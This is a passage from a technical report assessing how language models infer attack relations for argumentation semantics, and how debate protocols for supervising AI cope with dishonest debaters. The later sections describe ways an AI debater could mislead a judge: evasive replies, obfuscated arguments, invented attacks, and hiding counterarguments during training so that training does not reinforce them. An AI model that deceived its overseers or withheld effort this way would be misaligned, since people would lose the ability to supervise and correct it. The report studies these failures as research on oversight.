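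A low rate of self-attack is a weak test of accuracy. Speakers sometimes correct themselves or concede a point, so a few of these attacks may be real. A more serious problem is that the model receives the speaker's identity with each argument, so it could avoid every self-attack by labelling pairs by speaker and ignoring their content. Many of Polberg and Hunter's participants seem to have labelled pairs this way.

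The method also finds relations in about 80% of all pairs, and direct prompting finds them in 78%. At that rate, the method would find about 36 relations among the 45 pairs in a debate of ten arguments, while annotators who linked each argument after the first to one other would record nine.

### Omissions, inventions and reversals

An inferred attack relation may omit a real attack, include an invented one, or get the direction of a real one wrong. The tests differ in which of these errors they detect.

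| Test | Omissions | Inventions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a whole debate's graph | lower recall | lower precision | lower both |
| Labelling pairs within an essay paragraph | lower attack F1 | lower attack F1 | lower attack F1 |
| Labelling related pairs and a sample of unrelated ones | lower F1 | only in the sampled pairs | not tested |
| Choosing between attack and support | only attacks labelled as support | only supports labelled as attack | not tested |
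| Counting attacks on the same author | not tested | only self-attacks | not tested |

Even the first test does not report reversals separately. Suppose a debate contains ten attacks. One model identifies seven correctly and reverses the direction of the other three. Another identifies the same seven, misses three, and wrongly reports three between unrelated arguments. Both models have precision, recall and F1 of 0.7. If the lists were scored again ignoring direction, the first model would score 1 and the second would still score 0.7.

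Most of these studies avoid the problem of inferring an attack's direction by fixing it in advance. Polberg and Hunter asked only how later statements bore on earlier ones, and the log-probability method allows only attacks on earlier arguments, so neither can record two arguments that attack each other. The debates that Sanayei and colleagues used contain no cycles, so they do not test whether a model can recognise mutual attacks or other cycles, where the semantics give different results.

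Faugier and colleagues note that even experts cannot always tell how two arguments are related, and cite a study by Cramer and Guillaume on the direction of attacks. A high score on pairs whose direction is given does not measure how well a person or model handles that difficulty.

### Mistaken readers or no right answer

Low agreement between readers might mean that many of them made mistakes, or that the text leaves it unclear whether one claim attacks another. Polberg and Hunter's data contain signs of both.

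Mistakes about the relation between A and B are easy to spot, because "It would be good for them to receive flu shots" plainly counts against "staff do not need flu shots", and no sensible definition would make it support. At the first step, 18 of the 40 participants called it an attack and 18 called it support. The same participants answered again at four later steps, where an average of 64% chose attack. The wording of A and B had not changed, so some participants must have changed their minds. Polberg and Hunter attribute the early answers to confusion about the task.

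A reader who confuses stabilisers with preservatives is mistaken about vaccines but may still know how to identify an attack. Asking such readers to write down the premise they relied on would show where the disagreement lies, and someone could then check that premise.

The relation between D and A is different. D says that the virus also spreads by touch, so masks are not enough, and A says that staff do not need flu shots. Polberg and Hunter asked whether one statement was a reason against the other, and D can reasonably count as a reason against A. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) instructs its model to report an attack when an argument "directly contradicts, refutes, or undermines" another. A reader who reads "directly" strictly would say that D attacks only C. Two people who both understand the dialogue can therefore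 disagree about whether D attacks A.

Differences of this kind probably explain much of the gap between the nine relations that the annotators marked in a debate of ten arguments and the 36 that the model marked. The annotators recorded what each argument responds to, while the model answered a broader question, so neither number is an error rate. But an F1 score treats the annotators' graph as correct. A model that consistently applied a different definition would therefore appear to report attacks that don't exist, and more capable models would not necessarily score higher.

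Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking the same people about the same pairs twice, then a third time with a stricter definition. Answers that change between the first two rounds suggest carelessness or confusion, while agreement that rises only in the third suggests that the definition was unsettled.

Combining several readers' answers helps only with mistakes. Only 12 of the 40 participants marked all five intended attacks at the last step, but "attack" was the most common answer for each, so a vote on each pair would have recovered all five. A vote on D and A would also favor an attack, with 53% of the answers, but that shows only which definition of attack is more popular.

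## Experiments that compute acceptance from inferred attacks

Several systems now use a language model to find conflicts in text, record them as attacks and apply a semantics to the result. Researchers compare the output with a known result, such as the answer to a factual question or the winner of a debate. A high score is evidence that the whole procedure works, but it is evidence about the semantics only if the semantics affected the output. In many of these experiments it had no effect.

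### Checking facts with the grounded extension

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma test a method that answers factual questions from material retrieved from the web. Each item counts as one argument. A language model judges which items contradict each other, and a second model gives each item a credibility score. If two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other.

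One question asks whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. The headline of one news report describes a burn, but the body says the man tore his oesophagus by vomiting. The body scores 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the body attacks the headline, and the grounded extension excludes the headline. A model given only the retrieved items answered yes. When it was also given the credibility scores and a list of the accepted items, it correctly answered no.

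Every attack runs from a higher score to a lower one, so the graph has no cycles, and the grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics all return the same extension. One can find it by going through the items from most to least credible and accepting each one that is not attacked by any item already accepted. Equal scores produce no attack, so two equally credible items can both be accepted even if they contradict each other, whereas a mutual attack would normally leave both undecided.

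An extension never contains both an item and another item that attacks it, so the method accepts every item only when it has recorded no attacks. With ten items per question, it accepted all of them on most questions in all three test sets, even in CONFACT, which comes from a study of conflicting evidence.

| | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with all ten items accepted | 73.11% | 81.91% | 93.50% |
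| Accuracy of a model that reads the items | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| The same, with credibility scores and acceptance marks | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| The same, but adding them only if some item is not accepted | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 610 questions for CONFACT, 200 for AVeriTeC and 200 for DeepFact-Bench. If so, the grounded extension excluded at least one item on about 164, 36 and 13 questions respectively, and acceptance could distinguish between items only on those questions. Using the method on just those questions (last row of the table) gives about one more correct answer on CONFACT, five on AVeriTeC and two on DeepFact-Bench, gains so small that they could be due to chance.

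On CONFACT, using the method on every question added about twelve correct answers. If the runs differ only on questions that their procedures treat differently, all of these gains come from questions on which the method accepted everything. On those questions, the acceptance marks showed only that the system had found no attacks, which was known before anyone applied a semantics. Han and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which the method's advantage on CONFACT is 8.54 percentage points when some evidence is left out and 2.47 when none is. But the baseline in that comparison uses a different model, which may account for part of the advantage.

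They also tested the scores and marks separately on all the CONFACT questions. Accuracy was 78.23% with neither, 78.52% with the scores alone, 76.72% with the marks alone and 80.33% with both. The marks therefore raised accuracy when combined with the credibility scores and lowered it when used alone. The grounded extension was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the final model used it.

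Two related systems also pass the grounded extension to a model that makes the final judgement. As Han and colleagues describe them, ArgCheck (2026) collects evidence for fact-checking and ranks it by source, while LLM-ASPIC+ (2025) extracts preferences between rules from the text. Each system's accuracy depends on the final model as well as the semantics, because that model can ignore or misread the extension.

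### Strengths in place of statuses

A *gradual semantics* assigns each argument a numerical strength. Han and colleagues use one called DF-QuAD, a successor to the QuAD rule that Sanayei and colleagues used to rank arguments.

Every argument starts with a *base strength* b between 0 and 1. DF-QuAD combines its attackers into a single number A, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − strength) over all of them. For example, attackers with strengths 0.5 and 0.6 give A = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. It combines the supporters into a number S in the same way. The argument's final strength is

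b − b × (A − S) if the attack is at least as strong as the support

b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if the support is stronger

An argument with base strength 0.5, an attacker of strength 0.8 and a supporter of strength 0.4 has a final strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.3. If the attacker and supporter swapped strengths, the argument's final strength would be 0.7.

A defended argument recovers only part of its strength. In the chain a → b → c, where each argument has a base strength of 0.5, a stays at 0.5, b falls to 0.25 and c ends at 0.375, whereas the grounded semantics accepts a and c equally. If every base strength is 1, no argument supports another and the graph has no cycles, then every final strength is 0 or 1, and the arguments with strength 1 are exactly the grounded extension.

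DF-QuAD is also related to the constellations approach. A version with weighted attacks multiplies each attacker's strength by the weight of its attack. If all base strengths are 1 and each weight is the probability that the attack exists, this version gives the same formula as the constellations approach for a debate in which every remark answers one earlier remark. For example, if one reply attacks a claim, a second reply attacks the first, and both attacks have a weight of 0.7, both methods give the claim 0.79. With other base strengths, the result is still between 0 and 1 but is no longer a probability of acceptance.

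Freedman and colleagues introduced ArgLLM in 2025. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates their base strengths, and ArgLLM applies a gradual semantics to them. Han and colleagues adapt this approach to debates. For each speaker, a model writes an argument from that speaker's point of view and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim that a given side won. It then writes one argument to support something already in the graph and another to attack something in it. The instructions set whether these later arguments support or attack their targets, so part of the graph is the model's own continuation of the debate.

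Another model estimates the claim's own base strength from the transcript. It is a *decision model*, which returns scores for a fixed list of answers. The method predicts that the side won if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5. The table shows results for the deeper version of each graph on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.64% |
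| Language model judging directly | 74.38% |
| Gradual method, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Language model given the graph and all the estimates | 75.07% |
| Grounded method | 75.39% |
| Majority vote over five answers from the language model | 76.44% |
| Decision model judging directly | 76.99% |
| Gradual method | 78.41% |

The grounded method gets about 22 more questions right than the language model judging directly. Asking the model five times and taking the majority answer gets about 45 more right than judging directly, and uses no graph or semantics.

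The gradual method is the most accurate, but most of its accuracy comes from the decision model's initial estimate, which is right 76.99% of the time. If the claim starts at 0.5 instead, accuracy falls to 74.75%, below that of the grounded method. The arguments add about 31 correct answers to the decision model's total, and all of that net gain comes from questions where the model's confidence was below 0.8. On the roughly 1,270 questions where its confidence was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

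In a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour won over more of the audience, but the decision model gave that outcome only 0.385. Two rebuttals in the graph defended the outcome by weakening arguments against it, and its final strength was 0.526, which corrected the prediction. Without those rebuttals, the final strength was 0.492, and the prediction would still have been wrong.

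The comparison with the language model that received the same graph and estimates provides the most direct evidence about the gradual semantics. DF-QuAD outperformed that model by more than three percentage points, which shows that its formula combines the estimates better than the model does, though a simpler formula might do just as well. The result does not support the grounded semantics.

### Attacks assigned by rule

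*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses argumentation to settle disagreements about what new software must do. Five language-model agents each argue for one concern, such as safety or efficiency, and negotiate in pairs. Another model labels their messages as proposals, critiques and refinements. Three rules then determine the attacks. A critique attacks the proposal it rejects, and a refinement attacks both the proposal it replaces and the critique it answers. The rules use each message's role in the negotiation, so the system doesn't have to judge separately whether two claims conflict.

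The main example concerns how quickly a self-driving car must combine the data from its sensors:

1. Safety proposes allowing up to 500 milliseconds.
2. Efficiency objects that the limit must be 30.
3. Safety suggests a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a slower one for anomalies.
4. Efficiency asks for further conditions on the slower check.
5. Safety proposes a final design that meets them.
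6. Efficiency accepts the design.

The attacks are 2 → 1, 3 → 1, 3 → 2, 4 → 3, 5 → 3, 5 → 4 and 6 → 2. Nothing attacks 5 or 6, so both are accepted, and the claims they attack (2, 3 and 4) are rejected. Claim 1, the original proposal of 500 milliseconds, then has no accepted attacker, so it is accepted again, although its author has replaced it twice. The grounded extension is {1, 5, 6}.

Cheng and colleagues derive this extension in their text and defend it by arguing that the first proposal records the original intention, but their diagram lists only 5 and 6 as accepted. The semantics gives the correct result for these attacks. However, replacing a proposal differs from refuting it, because defeating the second version gives nobody a reason to return to the first. Adding an attack from 5 to 1 would solve the problem. Removing the attack from 6 to 2 would also solve it, because 2 would then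 be accepted and would defeat 1. That attack is the only one of the seven that the three rules do not produce.

ArgRE can also use a language model to look for conflicts between separate negotiations. It adds an attack if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, which Cheng and colleagues set at 0.85. No proposed attack reached the threshold in the main runs, so every attack came from the rules. The resulting graphs had no cycles, so by Dung's theorem their grounded and preferred extensions coincided.

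To produce cycles, Cheng and colleagues added a round in which agents from different negotiations criticise each other's accepted proposals if both need the same resource. This creates mutual attacks, and the semantics then give different results. The table gives averages over five projects. Coverage is the share of relevant clauses in safety and security standards that at least one accepted requirement satisfies.

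| | Pairwise negotiation only | With the extra round |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Attacks | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Size of the grounded extension | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Size of the preferred extension | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Coverage under the grounded semantics | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Coverage under the preferred semantics | 84.7% | 86.2% |

The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the exact figures need checking. With the extra round, two of the projects average 8.5 and 3.5 attacks. Neither figure can be the average of three runs, because each run has a whole number of attacks.

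The preferred semantics' higher coverage is also weak evidence in its favour, because accepting another requirement can never reduce coverage. A semantics that accepted everything would score highest. A version of the system without argumentation covered 98.2% of the clauses.

Cheng and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. At 0.50, the model added 18 attacks to the self-driving project and 9 to a bookkeeping project. In the self-driving project, 32% of the arguments then lay on cycles, so the choice of semantics began to matter there too. They interpret the added attacks as a sign of a hidden ability to detect conflicts, which a lower threshold brings out. But nobody checked whether these attacks were real or how they affected the final requirements. Cheng and colleagues describe the 0.85 threshold as favouring precision, but precision is undefined there because the model produced no attacks.

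ArgRE's strongest result concerns explanation. Three raters scored how well the system justified 21 requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.32 with the argument graph and 3.07 without argumentation. The raters agreed only modestly with each other, and without argumentation they saw just a list of requirements. The comparison therefore shows that some record of the reasoning is better than none, whichever semantics produced the verdict.

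### Agreement between judges

Different language models often rank the same arguments differently. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, try to reduce this disagreement by asking for smaller judgements. A model scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the first attacks the second, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a ranking:

strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

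Here *attack* is the sum of the attack scores on an argument, each multiplied by the attacker's own strength. *Defence* is the corresponding sum for arguments that attack its attackers. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the calculation repeats until the strengths converge.

Misra and colleagues tested six models as judges on 300 sets of machine-written arguments. They measured agreement between the models' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they order half the pairs the same way. When the models ranked independently written arguments directly, τ averaged 0.337, so two models put about 67% of pairs in the same order. With GRASP, τ averaged 0.623, or about 81% of pairs. For arguments written as a debate, τ rose from 0.309 with direct ranking to 0.626 with GRASP.

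The formula may contribute little to this improvement. GRASP's rankings are almost the reverse of a ranking by total incoming attack, with a correlation of about −0.96. In one variant, the correlation is −1.000 to three decimal places for the independently written arguments, and τ is still 0.604. Adding up the attack scores on each argument would therefore achieve nearly all the extra agreement without accounting for defence. This may be partly because each total combines at least 19 separate scores, so individual errors tend to cancel out.

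GRASP also needs no threshold for which scores count as attacks, whereas the grounded semantics would. In one debate, some judges gave a positive score to more than 95% of the ordered pairs, and others to between half and two thirds. If every positive score counted as an attack, every argument could be attacked, and the grounded extension would then be empty. With a threshold of 0.6, the judges' graphs visibly differed, although their scores were generally well correlated. The judges' scores may therefore produce similar GRASP rankings but different sets of accepted arguments.

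Misra and colleagues call the property they want to measure *structural sufficiency*. An argument has it if something attacks each of its attackers. This resembles defence, but the counterattack doesn't have to come from an acceptable argument. Consider the chain

d → c → b → a

The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b, so a is structurally sufficient. But the grounded semantics accepts d, rejects c, accepts b and rejects a. No admissible set contains a either, because it would also have to contain c, and nothing can defend c against d. Argument b is also structurally sufficient, so two arguments can both have this property even when one attacks the other.

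GRASP's numerical scores are closer to the grounded semantics on this chain. If each attack has a score of 1, the formula gives d a strength of 1, c 0.5, b about 1.07 and a about 0.63, so the two accepted arguments, b and d, rank highest. But b ranks above d, which is odd because b is attacked and d is not, and Misra and colleagues say that an unattacked argument should not rank below an attacked one.

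They also asked whether GRASP could predict which side of an online debate people had found more convincing. It was right in 49.3% of 5,717 debates, no better than chance. Always choosing the side against the motion would have been right in about 59% of the debates they kept after filtering. They conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness differ. That is plausible, but this test used an older, smaller model to infer the attacks, so the failure could also reflect poor attack scores.

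### What the benchmarks measure

These studies use different standards of success, and none of them is acceptability.

| Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Fact-checking by Han and colleagues | the true answer |
| Debates used by Han and colleagues | the actual outcome, such as a vote or a court ruling |
| Cheng and colleagues | coverage of standards, and raters' opinions of the justification |
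| Misra and colleagues, main test | the same ranking from different models |
| Misra and colleagues, online debates | the side that people found more convincing |

Answer accuracy can be a fair test of a fact-checking system, because rejecting unreliable evidence should help a model reach the right answer. Debate outcomes are less closely tied to acceptability. The six collections include online discussions where somebody may change their mind, United States Supreme Court rulings, and Wikipedia discussions about whether to delete an article. A side can win a vote with an argument that its opponents have answered, so even a perfect semantics applied to a perfect graph would sometimes predict the wrong winner.

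Pooling the six also hides large differences between them. The Wikipedia discussions supply 500 of the 2,186 questions, and the language model judging directly already gets 97.4% of those right. The closest match to scoring a formal debate is IQ2, a collection of public debates in which the side that gains more audience support wins. The gradual method and the decision model on its own were each right on 60.00% of these debates, and the language model judging directly on 59.05%.

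The semantics can also be fitted to people's reactions. In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues extract graphs from 600 debates and train a gradual semantics to predict whether a participant changed their mind. The model rates each statement for qualities such as clarity and emotional appeal, and training determines how much each quality counts. The participant's opinion before the debate sets the topic's starting strength. Pireaud and colleagues report that the trained semantics outperformed neural networks and language models on most measures.

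This is a sensible way to study persuasion, but it can't show that the inferred attacks are correct. Two expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.61 when they identified relations in ten of the debates, and the best language model's labels matched the experts' much less closely. If the extracted attacks were unreliable, training could give them little weight, and the predictions of opinions could still be accurate.

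Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, test whether language models can compute acceptance when the attacks are given rather than inferred. They give the models randomly generated graphs of 6 to 25 arguments and ask for the grounded or complete extensions. Success shows that a model can carry out this calculation, which a short program can already do without error.

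To test a semantics on inferred attacks, researchers would have to keep the graph fixed, change only the rule for acceptance, and compare the results with a standard that does not simply reward accepting more. An easy way to do this with the fact-checking method would be to compare the grounded semantics with a simpler rule that rejects every item contradicted by a more credible one, even if the more credible item has itself been rejected. The two rules differ only when an accepted item defends another, so the comparison would show whether defence improves the answers. Han and colleagues do not report such a comparison. These test sets may contain too few cases to detect a difference, because the grounded extension excluded items on only about 213 of the 1,010 questions, and defence needs at least two attacks in a row.

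## Whether a debate supplies the attack relation it needs

The people in those test debates were trying to persuade an audience and had no reason to influence a graph that someone might later draw of their arguments. But AI systems trained to win debates would learn to exploit whatever method the judge uses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such training as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. A human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiments.

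Neither this proposal nor the debate protocols that followed it use an argumentation semantics. The comparisons with attack graphs below are this report's own, except where it attributes one to a source.

### One line through the graph

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This exchange is one path through a tree of points and counterpoints, and it leaves out others, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's weather. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is too large to show to a person. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is evidence about the rest of the tree if strong opponents chose every step. Similarly, an amateur can judge which of two professional Go players is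 better by watching them play.

Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* describes a game in which a single win by the proponent is enough to show that her argument is in the grounded extension. Such a game forbids any remark that isn't one of the given attacks. A debate has no such rule, so the judge has to work out which remarks are attacks.

A single line of debate can also mislead the judge even when every attack in it is real. Suppose y and y′ both attack x, z attacks y, and nothing attacks y′. If the opponent chooses y, the judge sees only z → y → x and accepts x, although y′ defeats x in the full graph. The transcript is good evidence about x only if the opponent can find the best attack and wants to use it.

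### Replies that miss their target

Some replies are not attacks. Modgil counts a demand for reasons as an attack, because the other speaker then has to supply some, but conceding a point leaves the status of the earlier statement unchanged. Real speakers don't label which of their replies are attacks, and some have reason to make this unclear.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which two people debated physics puzzles. One argued honestly and the other defended a wrong answer. In free-form debates the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. If every reply counted as an attack, each of these evasions would defeat the question it avoided.

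Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced stricter rules. Each debater states a short argument made of several claims, and the other raises objections. The debater who made the argument can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge no longer has to guess which objections the debaters disagree about.

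These rules made a different problem more visible. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning avoided the current objection.

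This can be written as an incomplete framework with two uncertain attacks, one from each objection. Exactly one attack is present on each reading, so if the objections are sound, the argument is rejected in every completion. Yet the argument can survive any debate that follows only one objection, because the debater can hear the objection first and then choose the reading it doesn't attack.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which does not know what has happened since. If the copies consistently give one meaning, the honest debater pursues the objection that fits it, and otherwise shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues also suggested substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds.

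### Flaws that neither side can find

The grounded semantics accepts any argument that nothing attacks. Barnes and colleagues' rules were similar, since the judge assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. This assumption fails for an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly confirm with a standard test that the number is not prime, so he knows that Alice has made a false claim about at least one interval. To show which one, he would have to find a factor,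 and no known method does that efficiently. If he guesses and Alice splits each interval into ten, his chance of having chosen an interval that contains a factor falls roughly tenfold with each round.

In the full graph, a statement naming one of the factors would attack one of Alice's claims, and nothing would attack that statement. But nobody can produce the statement, so the transcript lacks both it and its attack. A reader who correctly identified every attack in the transcript would still find no answer to Alice's claims about the intervals.

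Bob can at least report his test result, which contradicts Alice's conclusion but doesn't show where her argument goes wrong. If the two arguments are recorded as attacking each other, both remain undecided under the grounded semantics unless somebody ranks one above the other.

A human debater had the same difficulty with a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that both jets must travel equally far, at least without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the mistake in an argument from the Bernoulli principle that one jet would go farther. Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to rule on one small claim rather than weigh the two arguments as wholes, because they thought this was more likely to work for subjects the judge does not understand.

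### Attacks that a debater invents

A debater can also present an irrelevant remark as an objection. If nothing really attacks x and the opponent responds with a plausible but irrelevant remark y, the result depends on what the judge records.

| Recorded attacks | Status of x under the grounded semantics | Preferred extensions containing x |
|---|---|---|
| none | accepted | all |
| x and y attack each other | undecided | one of two |
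| y attacks x | rejected | none |
| y attacks x, and z attacks y | accepted | all |

One false mutual attack is therefore enough to make x undecided, and one false unanswered attack is enough to make it rejected. Either error can spread to other arguments. If x was the only attacker of an argument w, w becomes undecided in the second row and accepted in the third.

Replying, as in the last row, does not reliably protect the victim, because the opponent can invent an attack on z as well. If every reply counts as a one-way attack, whoever speaks last wins. If every reply counts as a mutual attack, replying doesn't help, because the grounded extension then contains only unattacked arguments.

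*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language in which AI systems can record scientific claims and the arguments about them. It uses grounded semantics by default and treats claims as contested if their only support comes from arguments in an unresolved cycle of mutual attacks. This caution is sensible when the attacks are real, so whether it is justified depends on how strictly the system tests whether one argument attacks another.

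Amgoud and Vesic's result implies that a false attack never helps its target, so a debater who wants to defeat x risks nothing by inventing attacks on it, unless the judge penalises failed attempts. If the judge mistakes 5% of irrelevant remarks for attacks, and the errors are independent, an opponent who makes twenty such remarks has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A trained debater could do better by learning which remarks fool the judge. Error rates measured on ordinary debates may therefore greatly understate the errors in debates between systems trained to win.

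Irving and colleagues' own experiment did not allow this kind of invention. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed, and could only reveal its pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not make any up. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if what the debaters reveal in this way cannot be a lie.

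### Arguments that a debater hides

A speaker may also gain by keeping quiet. Ann wants to hold a fair outdoors (r). Somebody objects that rain is forecast (s), and somebody else replies that the forecast is a week old (q). Ann knows that this morning's forecast also predicts rain (p). The full graph is

p → q → s → r

If Ann reveals p, the grounded extension is {p, s}, and her proposal is rejected. If she hides p, the extension is {q, r}, and her proposal is accepted because she has misled everyone without saying anything false.

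*Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory concerned with designing rules under which self-interested agents behave in a desired way, such as telling the truth. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied it to agents who each know certain arguments and decide which to reveal. The rule computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. It is *strategy-proof* if an agent can never do better by hiding arguments, whatever the others do.

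Rahwan and Larson found a condition under which the grounded semantics is strategy-proof for agents who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. Ann's case helps explain why a condition is needed. With these preferences she gains nothing by hiding p, since one of her two arguments is accepted either way. But if s also attacked a second proposal of hers, hiding p would get two arguments accepted instead of one. This is because p leads to r through three attacks, and an odd number of attacks makes p count against r. If no path with an odd number of attacks connects any of an agent's arguments, each argument she reveals can only help her others, so she never gains by hiding one.

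Agents more often care about one particular claim, as Ann does. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé worked out when the grounded semantics is strategy-proof for such agents. They also gave the first analysis of agents who can lie about their arguments as well as hide them.

All these results take the attacks as given. According to *50, Argumentation and Game Theory* (2009), a blogger's notes on a chapter by Rahwan and Larson, the chapter assumes that all agents share the same attack relation and that an external verifier prevents them from making up arguments. A guarantee against hiding would not stop Ann from trying to persuade the judge that some irrelevant remark attacked s. If she succeeded, she would not need to hide p.

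Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, make the same observation about this research, and their model needs no attack relation. In their example, a politician asks two economists with opposing views on the minimum wage for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 suitable examples and the other has 8, so both can supply four. To learn who has more, the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four in advance and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the one with 8 from only 70, so the latter would win about 0.2% of the time. This works only if the politician can check every example and the better side has more of them.

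AI debaters might also hide arguments because they don't want people to know about them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider this possibility in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A system could avoid good counterarguments during training, giving up some reward so that training doesn't reinforce their use. The judge would then see an unanswered claim and have no sign that an answer existed. Buhl and colleagues say their safety case requires evidence against this, and that nobody currently knows how to obtain it reliably.

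### Asking the judge about one step

The best reply to these worries is that the judge never has to construct the attack graph. In a recursive debate the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement, and the judge rules only on the last small claim. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes lie below some limit. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half. If the total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Mistakes about how earlier remarks relate to one another don't affect the verdict.

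This version requires Bob to know which half is wrong, and an obfuscated argument prevents him from knowing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have Alice break her claim into subclaims and Bob estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right about the direction. Suppose that one of q subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 1/q of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 1/q, so she gains very little and can no longer win the debate through an undetected flaw.

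Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward with computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice wins only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, whose definition of stability did not support the proof.

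*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must fail to support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one at random, without knowing which papers are bad. If Alice instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could overturn her claim, and Bob wins by pointing out that her claim is too sensitive.

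The protocol sets a limit ρ on this sensitivity, which is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching the false claim. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every final subclaim would take 99³ judgements, or almost a million.

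Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. If protocols can use human judgement only by asking questions, any other protocol needs at least roughly ρᵈ of them.

These theorems don't establish whether people judge the final claims correctly. Buhl and colleagues list reliable human input as a separate assumption. They also report that debate has improved judges' accuracy in experiments where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not in settings where they had little or no such advantage.

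The protocol also has difficulty checking claims that an argument is accepted. An argument is in the grounded extension only if all its attackers are rejected, so if it has twenty attackers, a mistake about one of them can overturn the verdict. In Li and colleagues' terms, the claim that this argument is accepted has a sensitivity of 20. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose for making the claim even if it were true. Raising the limit to 20 would let her make it, but if she were wrong about one attacker, Bob would have only a one in twenty chance of picking it. Claims that an argument is rejected are easier to check, because Alice has to name only one accepted attacker.

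Li and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees in advance on how the subclaims determine the main claim, and that a person can easily verify that a proposed set of subclaims settles it. For a claim of acceptance, the judge would have to confirm that Alice's list includes every argument that attacks the one under discussion and none that only appears to. Under the protocol, the judge can ignore the rest of the graph but still needs to know these attacks.
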